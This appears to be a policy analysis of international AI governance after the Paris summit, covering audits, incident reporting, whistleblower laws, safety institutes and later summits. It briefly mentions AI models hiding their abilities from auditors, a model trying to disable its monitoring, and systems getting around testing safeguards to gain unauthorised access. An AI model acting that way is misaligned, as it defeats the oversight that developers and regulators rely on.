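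Outside auditors have their own conflict of interest if the developer chooses them, pays them and decides what they may look at. In its statement, AI Safety Connect addresses part of this by asking that auditors, not companies, set the scope of tests and be free to publish what they find. Such independence can't improve the tests, and a model that hides its abilities from its developer could hide them from an auditor too. But auditors can also use records and interviews to check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, or delayed a release when it had promised to. The survey option included that kind of check on past promises, which could start before the science of testing models improves.

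### Crisis plans

The third option was to create ways to "identify, mitigate, and contain urgent AI risks". Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, explains in the survey paper that governments need up-to-date incident response plans and the legal powers to intervene. The Paris statement has nothing on emergencies.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* goes into more detail, drawing on a second London session in December 2025, where 36 experts disagreed about what an incident is. Some definitions cover only proven harm to health, property or rights, and would miss early warnings. Others include near misses, such as a model's failed attempt to disable its monitoring, and could overwhelm regulators with reports. As a compromise, The Future Society proposes compulsory reporting for severe incidents and voluntary reporting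 for near misses.

Somebody then has to act on the reports. The Future Society recommends emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds and clear rules on who leads, though it doesn't propose specific thresholds. Suppose the threshold were an AI agent running on servers its developer doesn't control. Once investigators confirmed this, a designated official could order the developer to suspend the model and warn the companies hosting the servers, without first settling who was in charge. Developers would also install "circuit breakers", modelled on the rules that halt trading when markets fall too fast, to stop a system automatically when risk passes a set level.

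Crisis plans need practice. Aviation and nuclear operators have to run emergency exercises, but the experts in London thought that many organisations working with AI had never tested their response plans.

Reporting rules are the most developed part. The EU code requires developers to send a first report within two days if a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. California gives developers 15 days to inform its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. India has announced a national database of AI incidents.

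Much less is in place across borders. Macron presented the Paris Call as a commitment to share alerts about serious incidents, but in the text the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing such information and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Few authorities have the power to intervene. The AI Act allows the Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under the Paris Call, developers keep control and promise to build in ways of halting any model they operate themselves, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. That promise is useful for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't switch off other people's copies. The Future Society also says that most of the technical expertise in government is in the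 AI safety institutes, which have no enforcement powers, while the regulators who have those powers lack the expertise.

Some of the experts in London objected to imposing requirements before any harm had happened. They considered such rules burdensome and speculative, and expected opponents to attack them as overreach. They preferred to build capacity in response to real incidents. Others replied that some harms spread quickly and can't be undone. The argument for waiting has weakened since. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Drills and agreed contact points are also hard to oppose as burdensome, because they are cheap and don't restrict what anyone may build.

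### Whistleblowers

Employees can see problems that auditors and regulators miss, particularly when a company uses a new model internally for months before releasing it. The fourth option would protect people who expose "AI-related malpractices or safety violations" from retaliation. Karl Koch, who founded a non-profit for AI whistleblowers, calls such protection "a uniquely efficient tool" in the survey paper and wants at least the United States, China and Israel to have national laws providing it. The Paris statement doesn't mention whistleblowers.

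The EU and California now have relevant laws, and members of the US Congress have proposed one:

| | Who is protected | For disclosing what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer's internal channel or a public authority; the public in limited circumstances |
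| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to investigate |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or supervisors |

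California's protections took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's directive has covered reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025, but it had not become law by the end of that year.

The European and Californian laws have nearly opposite gaps. The EU protects almost anyone who works for a developer, but only if they report a breach of the law, so an engineer would be taking a risk by reporting alarming model behavior that no rule forbids. California's SB 53 protects people who report dangers even where nobody has broken a law, but only if safety is part of their job. A contractor, or an engineer on another team, can't rely on it to report the same evidence. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths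 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Evidence that a hiring system discriminates would not qualify. The federal bill would close several of these gaps, since it covers contractors and dangers that don't involve a breach of the law.

The Future Society wants legislators to go further by explicitly protecting people who report harms they foresee, and by voiding non-disclosure agreements when companies use them to keep such reports from the authorities. In the Paris Call, governments promise "secure and confidential channels" for people with reasonable concerns about systemic risks. They don't qualify that promise with "where appropriate", but a channel doesn't stop an employer from firing someone who uses it, so signatories without a suitable employment law would still have to pass one.

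Companies can fairly object that disclosures might expose trade secrets or show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. Existing laws reduce that risk by directing reports mainly to managers and public authorities, who can investigate without publishing the details. The protection then depends on the authority that receives the report, and regulators often lack the expertise to judge a technical warning from inside an AI company.

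## The six lower-ranked priorities: participation, shared knowledge, public benefit and summits

The Paris summit did more for the measures that the 44 organisations ranked near the bottom than for the top four, which got almost nothing. "AI for Good", ranked eighth, got a $400 million foundation. Sustainability and labour, ranked ninth, got observatories, an energy leaderboard and a coalition. The French hosts also announced that India would hold the next summit, in line with the tenth measure. Results for the fifth to seventh measures were mixed. Ten civil society organisations sat on a summit working group, governments repeated an earlier promise to create a scientific panel, and the declaration left out the AI safety institutes.

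The organisations voted after the summit, which may partly explain why governments' priorities appear to be the reverse of civil society's. Jeanmaire and colleagues present the ranking as showing where respondents saw "the most urgent need for immediate action". Public-interest AI had just received $400 million, so in late February an organisation that cared equally about it and red lines had a good reason to put red lines first. Some of the apparent reversal may therefore come from respondents ranking highest what the summit had left undone. Only a vote before the summit could have separated this effect from a real difference in priorities.

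### Civil society participation

The fifth option was a strong role for civil society, including organisations from the Global South, in "agenda-setting, expert groups, and oversight". Renaissance Numérique's *AI Governance* (2025), published just before the summit, covers the obstacles to such a role. It draws on three meetings with more than 60 experts.

Some of the obstacles are practical. Official questionnaires can run to dozens of pages and require both legal and technical knowledge, which few organisations have. Funders prefer to pay for projects, so money for running costs is scarce. Some of the available money comes from the industry. A Stanford University database lists 130 non-commercial organisations working on "safe", "responsible", "trustworthy" or "ethical" AI, and Google, Microsoft and IBM are among their most common funders. Few of the 130 represent people in Asia, Africa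 or Latin America.

Other obstacles lie in how institutions make decisions. Civil society has the most influence at the start, when it can push an issue onto the agenda, and at the end, when it can criticise the results. It has the least when an institution approves the decision. Selection for expert groups is often informal, and one participant said that getting into a standards working group depended on knowing someone inside, such as its chair.

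Renaissance Numérique made three proposals to the Paris organisers:

- **Open selection:** institutions should publish how they choose civil society members for expert groups, and look beyond the best-known organisations.
- **A duty to respond:** institutions that ask for contributions should report back on how they used them.
- **Funding:** governments should set up dedicated funds, and working groups should budget for civil society's participation.

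The duty to respond is the least demanding of these and probably the most useful. A government would have to give reasons but wouldn't have to accept anything. Under it, the French hosts would have had to answer the experts' 15 deliverables one by one, and The Future Society would not have needed to estimate how much of the consultation the summit had implemented.

The Paris summit gave civil society more than the declaration's sentence about inclusive dialogue. According to co-chairs Singh and Verdier in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a working group of 29 states, 10 civil society organisations, 7 technology companies and 6 international organisations met for seven months before the summit. Civil society had about a fifth of the seats, more than the companies. But the group was mapping the field rather than negotiating rules, and its discussions of how to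 make different countries' standards compatible were inconclusive. The rapporteurs did not publish the group's review of existing governance initiatives because they couldn't verify what each organisation had reported about itself. Their caution was reasonable, but it left civil society organisations outside the group with nothing to check or respond to.

In the survey paper, Jhalak Kakkar, who directs the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University in Delhi, argues for including the Global South. AI is often built far from where people will use it, and systems designed in rich settings frequently cause unintended harm in poorer ones. Local organisations know the conditions that determine whether a system helps or harms people. Suppose a health chatbot passes every safety test in English but misunderstands how Hausa speakers describe a symptom. An evaluator in London would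 probably miss this, while nurses in northern Nigeria might spot it within weeks. Kakkar's argument is about information as well as fairness, and it supports involving these organisations in testing and incident reporting more strongly than it supports giving them more speaking slots at summits.

Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, use game theory to argue for participation everywhere. They think that states competing over AI are stuck in an outcome that is bad for all of them, and that bringing in other players could get them out. This works only if the new players can affect what the others gain or lose. An organisation that governments consult and then ignore can't do that, which is presumably why Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro also want civil society to have secure funding and alliances with regulators.

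Civil society also disagrees about whom it should speak for. Renaissance Numérique warns of "the threat of longtermism", the view that improving the far future should take priority. It counts 21 organisations in the Stanford database that promote this view or the related effective altruism movement, and argues that their focus on speculative risks draws attention away from proven harms such as discrimination. Two months later it co-published a ranking whose top option covers "uncontrollable" AI systems. The two positions are compatible, since that option also covers human rights violations, but they suggest that support for red lines came from groups with quite different worries.

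The largest new opening for civil society since Paris is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions welcomed the Dialogue as an important start, but found that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that civil society had few chances to engage directly with governments.

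Several of their requests for the second Dialogue are basic. They want help with visas, confirmation for speakers that they are on the list, two weeks' notice of panel changes, and a way to contribute for people who can't attend or don't get to speak. They also want the co-chairs' summary to call for bans or moratoria on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that meaningfully adds to chemical, biological or nuclear threats. This is better evidence of support for red lines than the survey alone, although some of the 44 anonymous respondents may belong to the same coalitions.

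### Safety institutes and scientific reports

The sixth option was to support the International Network of AI Safety Institutes so that it could share research, auditing standards and best practices "across regions". Governments founded the network in November 2024 to develop shared ways of testing advanced AI. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America. India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, isn't a member.

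The copy of the Paris declaration from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) doesn't mention the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex reported the renaming under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

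The new name describes the work fairly well. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guidance, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The guidance covers how outside evaluators can choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, get the best performance out of a model during a test, and log and debug the process.

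These details can decide a result. If one evaluator gives a model a single attempt at each task and another gives it ten attempts and a search tool, the second may report a dangerous ability that the first missed. A regulator comparing the two reports would not know whether the model had changed or only the test. Shared methods therefore help with the survey's second priority, independent audits. Three member institutes also published papers on related problems. Singapore's paper covers testing whole AI systems instead of only the models inside them. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, and withhold only sensitive details, such as test data on weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. France's paper covers what to test first when time and computing power are short. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

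The network took 20 months to produce this guidance, and the network can't make developers submit to tests. Its members also have their own interests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency whose AI centre represents the country in the network, promised to keep advocating there for "U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. Still, the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration but has stayed in this group, whose work is technical and non-binding.

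The seventh option was to publish regular, independent and global scientific reports on AI's risks, its real effects and the gaps in its governance. One such report, the first full International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, had already come out at the end of January 2025. *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the British technology trade association techUK, counts the report among the summit's four main developments. The report was the work of 96 experts, including an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them, but makes no policy recommendations.

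The Paris declaration names science as one of its three guiding principles but never refers to the report. The omission is partly excusable, because a near-final draft of the declaration was circulating within a day or so of the report's publication. But the experts had published an interim version in May 2024, which gave governments almost nine months to consider the main findings. A second edition of the report followed in February 2026.

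The UN now has its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 researchers from different regions and disciplines. It published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. According to the Global Network Initiative, the panel warned that AI can erode people's shared sense of reality and questioned whether existing liability law can hold multinational companies responsible for harm from their AI products. The liability question is the kind of governance gap that the survey option would have scientists identify, and that the Safety Report's experts leave to policymakers.

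In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) wants the panel to supply evidence, the Dialogue to turn it into direction for policymakers, and the network of institutes to help define what to measure. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI and co-led a session of the Dialogue, so this is partly a case for institutions Finlay was helping to build. The division of labour makes sense, but it doesn't oblige governments to act on what the scientists find. Of the six lower-ranked measures, scientific reporting has probably come closest to what respondents asked for, and it is also one of the least demanding for governments and companies.

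### "AI for Good", sustainability and work

The eighth option was investment in large "AI for Good" collaborations in fields such as health, climate and education. The Paris summit produced Current AI, a foundation that makes grants for public-interest projects. Fortune (2025) reported an initial endowment of $400 million and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. The foundation's launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists three areas of work: wider access to useful datasets, open standards and tools, and accountability, including auditing. The foundation's priorities include health, science and linguistic diversity but not climate, though it plans to develop ways to measure AI's environmental impact.

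Progress has been slow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reported in July 2026 that the foundation had "just started spending", 17 months after its launch. Commitments had hardly grown and stood at a little over $400 million, including €100 million from France. If the five years run from the launch, Current AI has to raise about $2.1 billion in the remaining three and a half years, or roughly $600 million a year. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, wants to build a free "public option" for AI, comparable to the early web. A farmer in rural India, for instance, could use it to identify a plant disease in her own language.

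Google is one of the core funders of this alternative to big technology companies. Bdeir points out that the backers are "funders", not investors, and expect no return. They could still decline to renew their support if the foundation became a serious competitor. A larger share of public money would reduce that risk.

In the survey paper, B Cavello of Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, proposes a stricter test for such projects, based on measuring their effect on things like living standards and publishing the results. It is much too early to judge Current AI by that standard, since the foundation has only begun to make grants and has few effects to measure.

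The ninth option was to build sustainability, equity and labour protections into AI governance. On labour, the declaration supports a network of observatories to study how AI affects workplaces, training and education. If an observatory found, for example, that employers were replacing junior accountants but not senior ones, a government could fund retraining before a whole cohort of graduates failed to find work. But the option was to build in protections, and an observatory's findings don't give employees any right to notice, consultation or compensation.

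The summit produced more on the environment, and most of it also concerns measurement. The AI Energy Score leaderboard compares how much electricity models use on the same tasks, so that buyers can choose an efficient one. In December 2025 its maintainers extended it to reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps and use far more energy. The International Energy Agency opened an observatory on AI's energy use in April 2025. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union launched a coalition for sustainable AI, whose 91 members include 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to techUK. The coalition aims to give the environment the same weight in international discussions as AI's security and ethics.

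More than 100 civil society organisations had wanted tougher measures. Their five demands, in Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit*, begin with phasing out fossil fuels and "bringing computing within limits". An efficiency leaderboard is useful for choosing between models, but it can't limit total computing. If a new model uses half as much energy per question but people ask it three times as many questions, total energy consumption rises by 50%.

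Equity got the least attention of the three. The coalitions behind the UN read-out argue that developing countries bear a disproportionate share of the harm from mining, energy use and exploitative labour, while the profits go elsewhere. They want mandatory environmental and human rights assessments along the whole supply chain, with public disclosure and a say for affected communities. They also want the second Dialogue to name AI's environmental footprint explicitly, which suggests that the first did not address it enough.

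### Regular summits and the calls for a global framework

The lowest-ranked option was to hold regular high-level AI summits "modeled on multilateral environmental conferences". The best-known of these are the annual UN climate conferences, held under the 1992 climate convention, a treaty that requires its member states to report on their emissions. A permanent secretariat prepares the meetings and keeps the records, and accredited organisations attend as observers. Governments can also negotiate further agreements there, as they did with the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

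The AI summits have only the meetings in common with the climate model. Each host picks the agenda and even the name, and no state had to report on what it had done about the risk thresholds planned in Seoul. That helps explain how the thresholds could be dropped from the declaration nine months later. Copying the climate model would make it harder to drop commitments this way, but it would also import the model's weaknesses, especially consensus decision-making, which lets a few reluctant governments delay or dilute an agreement.

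Respondents could favour such summits and still rank them last. A summit is a place to agree on other things, so an organisation that wanted binding red lines would naturally put the red lines first. The meetings were also going to continue without any campaign for them, because India had already agreed to host the next one. And Jeanmaire and colleagues treated it as an important opportunity, which would be odd if they thought their respondents opposed summits. They recommended that it should:

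- set up technical working groups to define red lines and risk thresholds
- check whether companies and governments had kept earlier safety commitments
- develop standard methods of independent verification that work across borders
- create crisis protocols with clear thresholds for intervention
- give civil society a transparent and fair way to take part.

They expected the summit in November 2025, but it took place in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. The declaration relies on voluntary initiatives. The closest to the third recommendation is a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. Leading AI companies also voluntarily committed to share data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. The language testing partly addresses Kakkar's concern, because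 it could reveal failures that English-language tests miss.

The other recommendations made little progress. By late 2026 governments had not opened negotiations on red lines, and a shared system for incident alerts was only an idea to explore. The coalitions' complaints about Geneva show that participation remained a problem at the UN as well. The United States and Britain supported the New Delhi summit's text, as they had not in Paris, but it required very little of anyone.

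Two leaders called for stronger international agreement on AI in November 2026. On the 23rd, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

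Independent checks and incident disclosure match parts of the survey's second and third priorities, and a firm rule on human control would be close to a red line against uncontrollable systems. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Slow international talks could therefore delay British legislation.

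A compact among G20 members would reach most of the leading developers, because the group includes the United States and China, but most countries of the Global South have no seat of their own there. The UN includes all of them, but agreement among its 193 member states within a year would be unusually fast.
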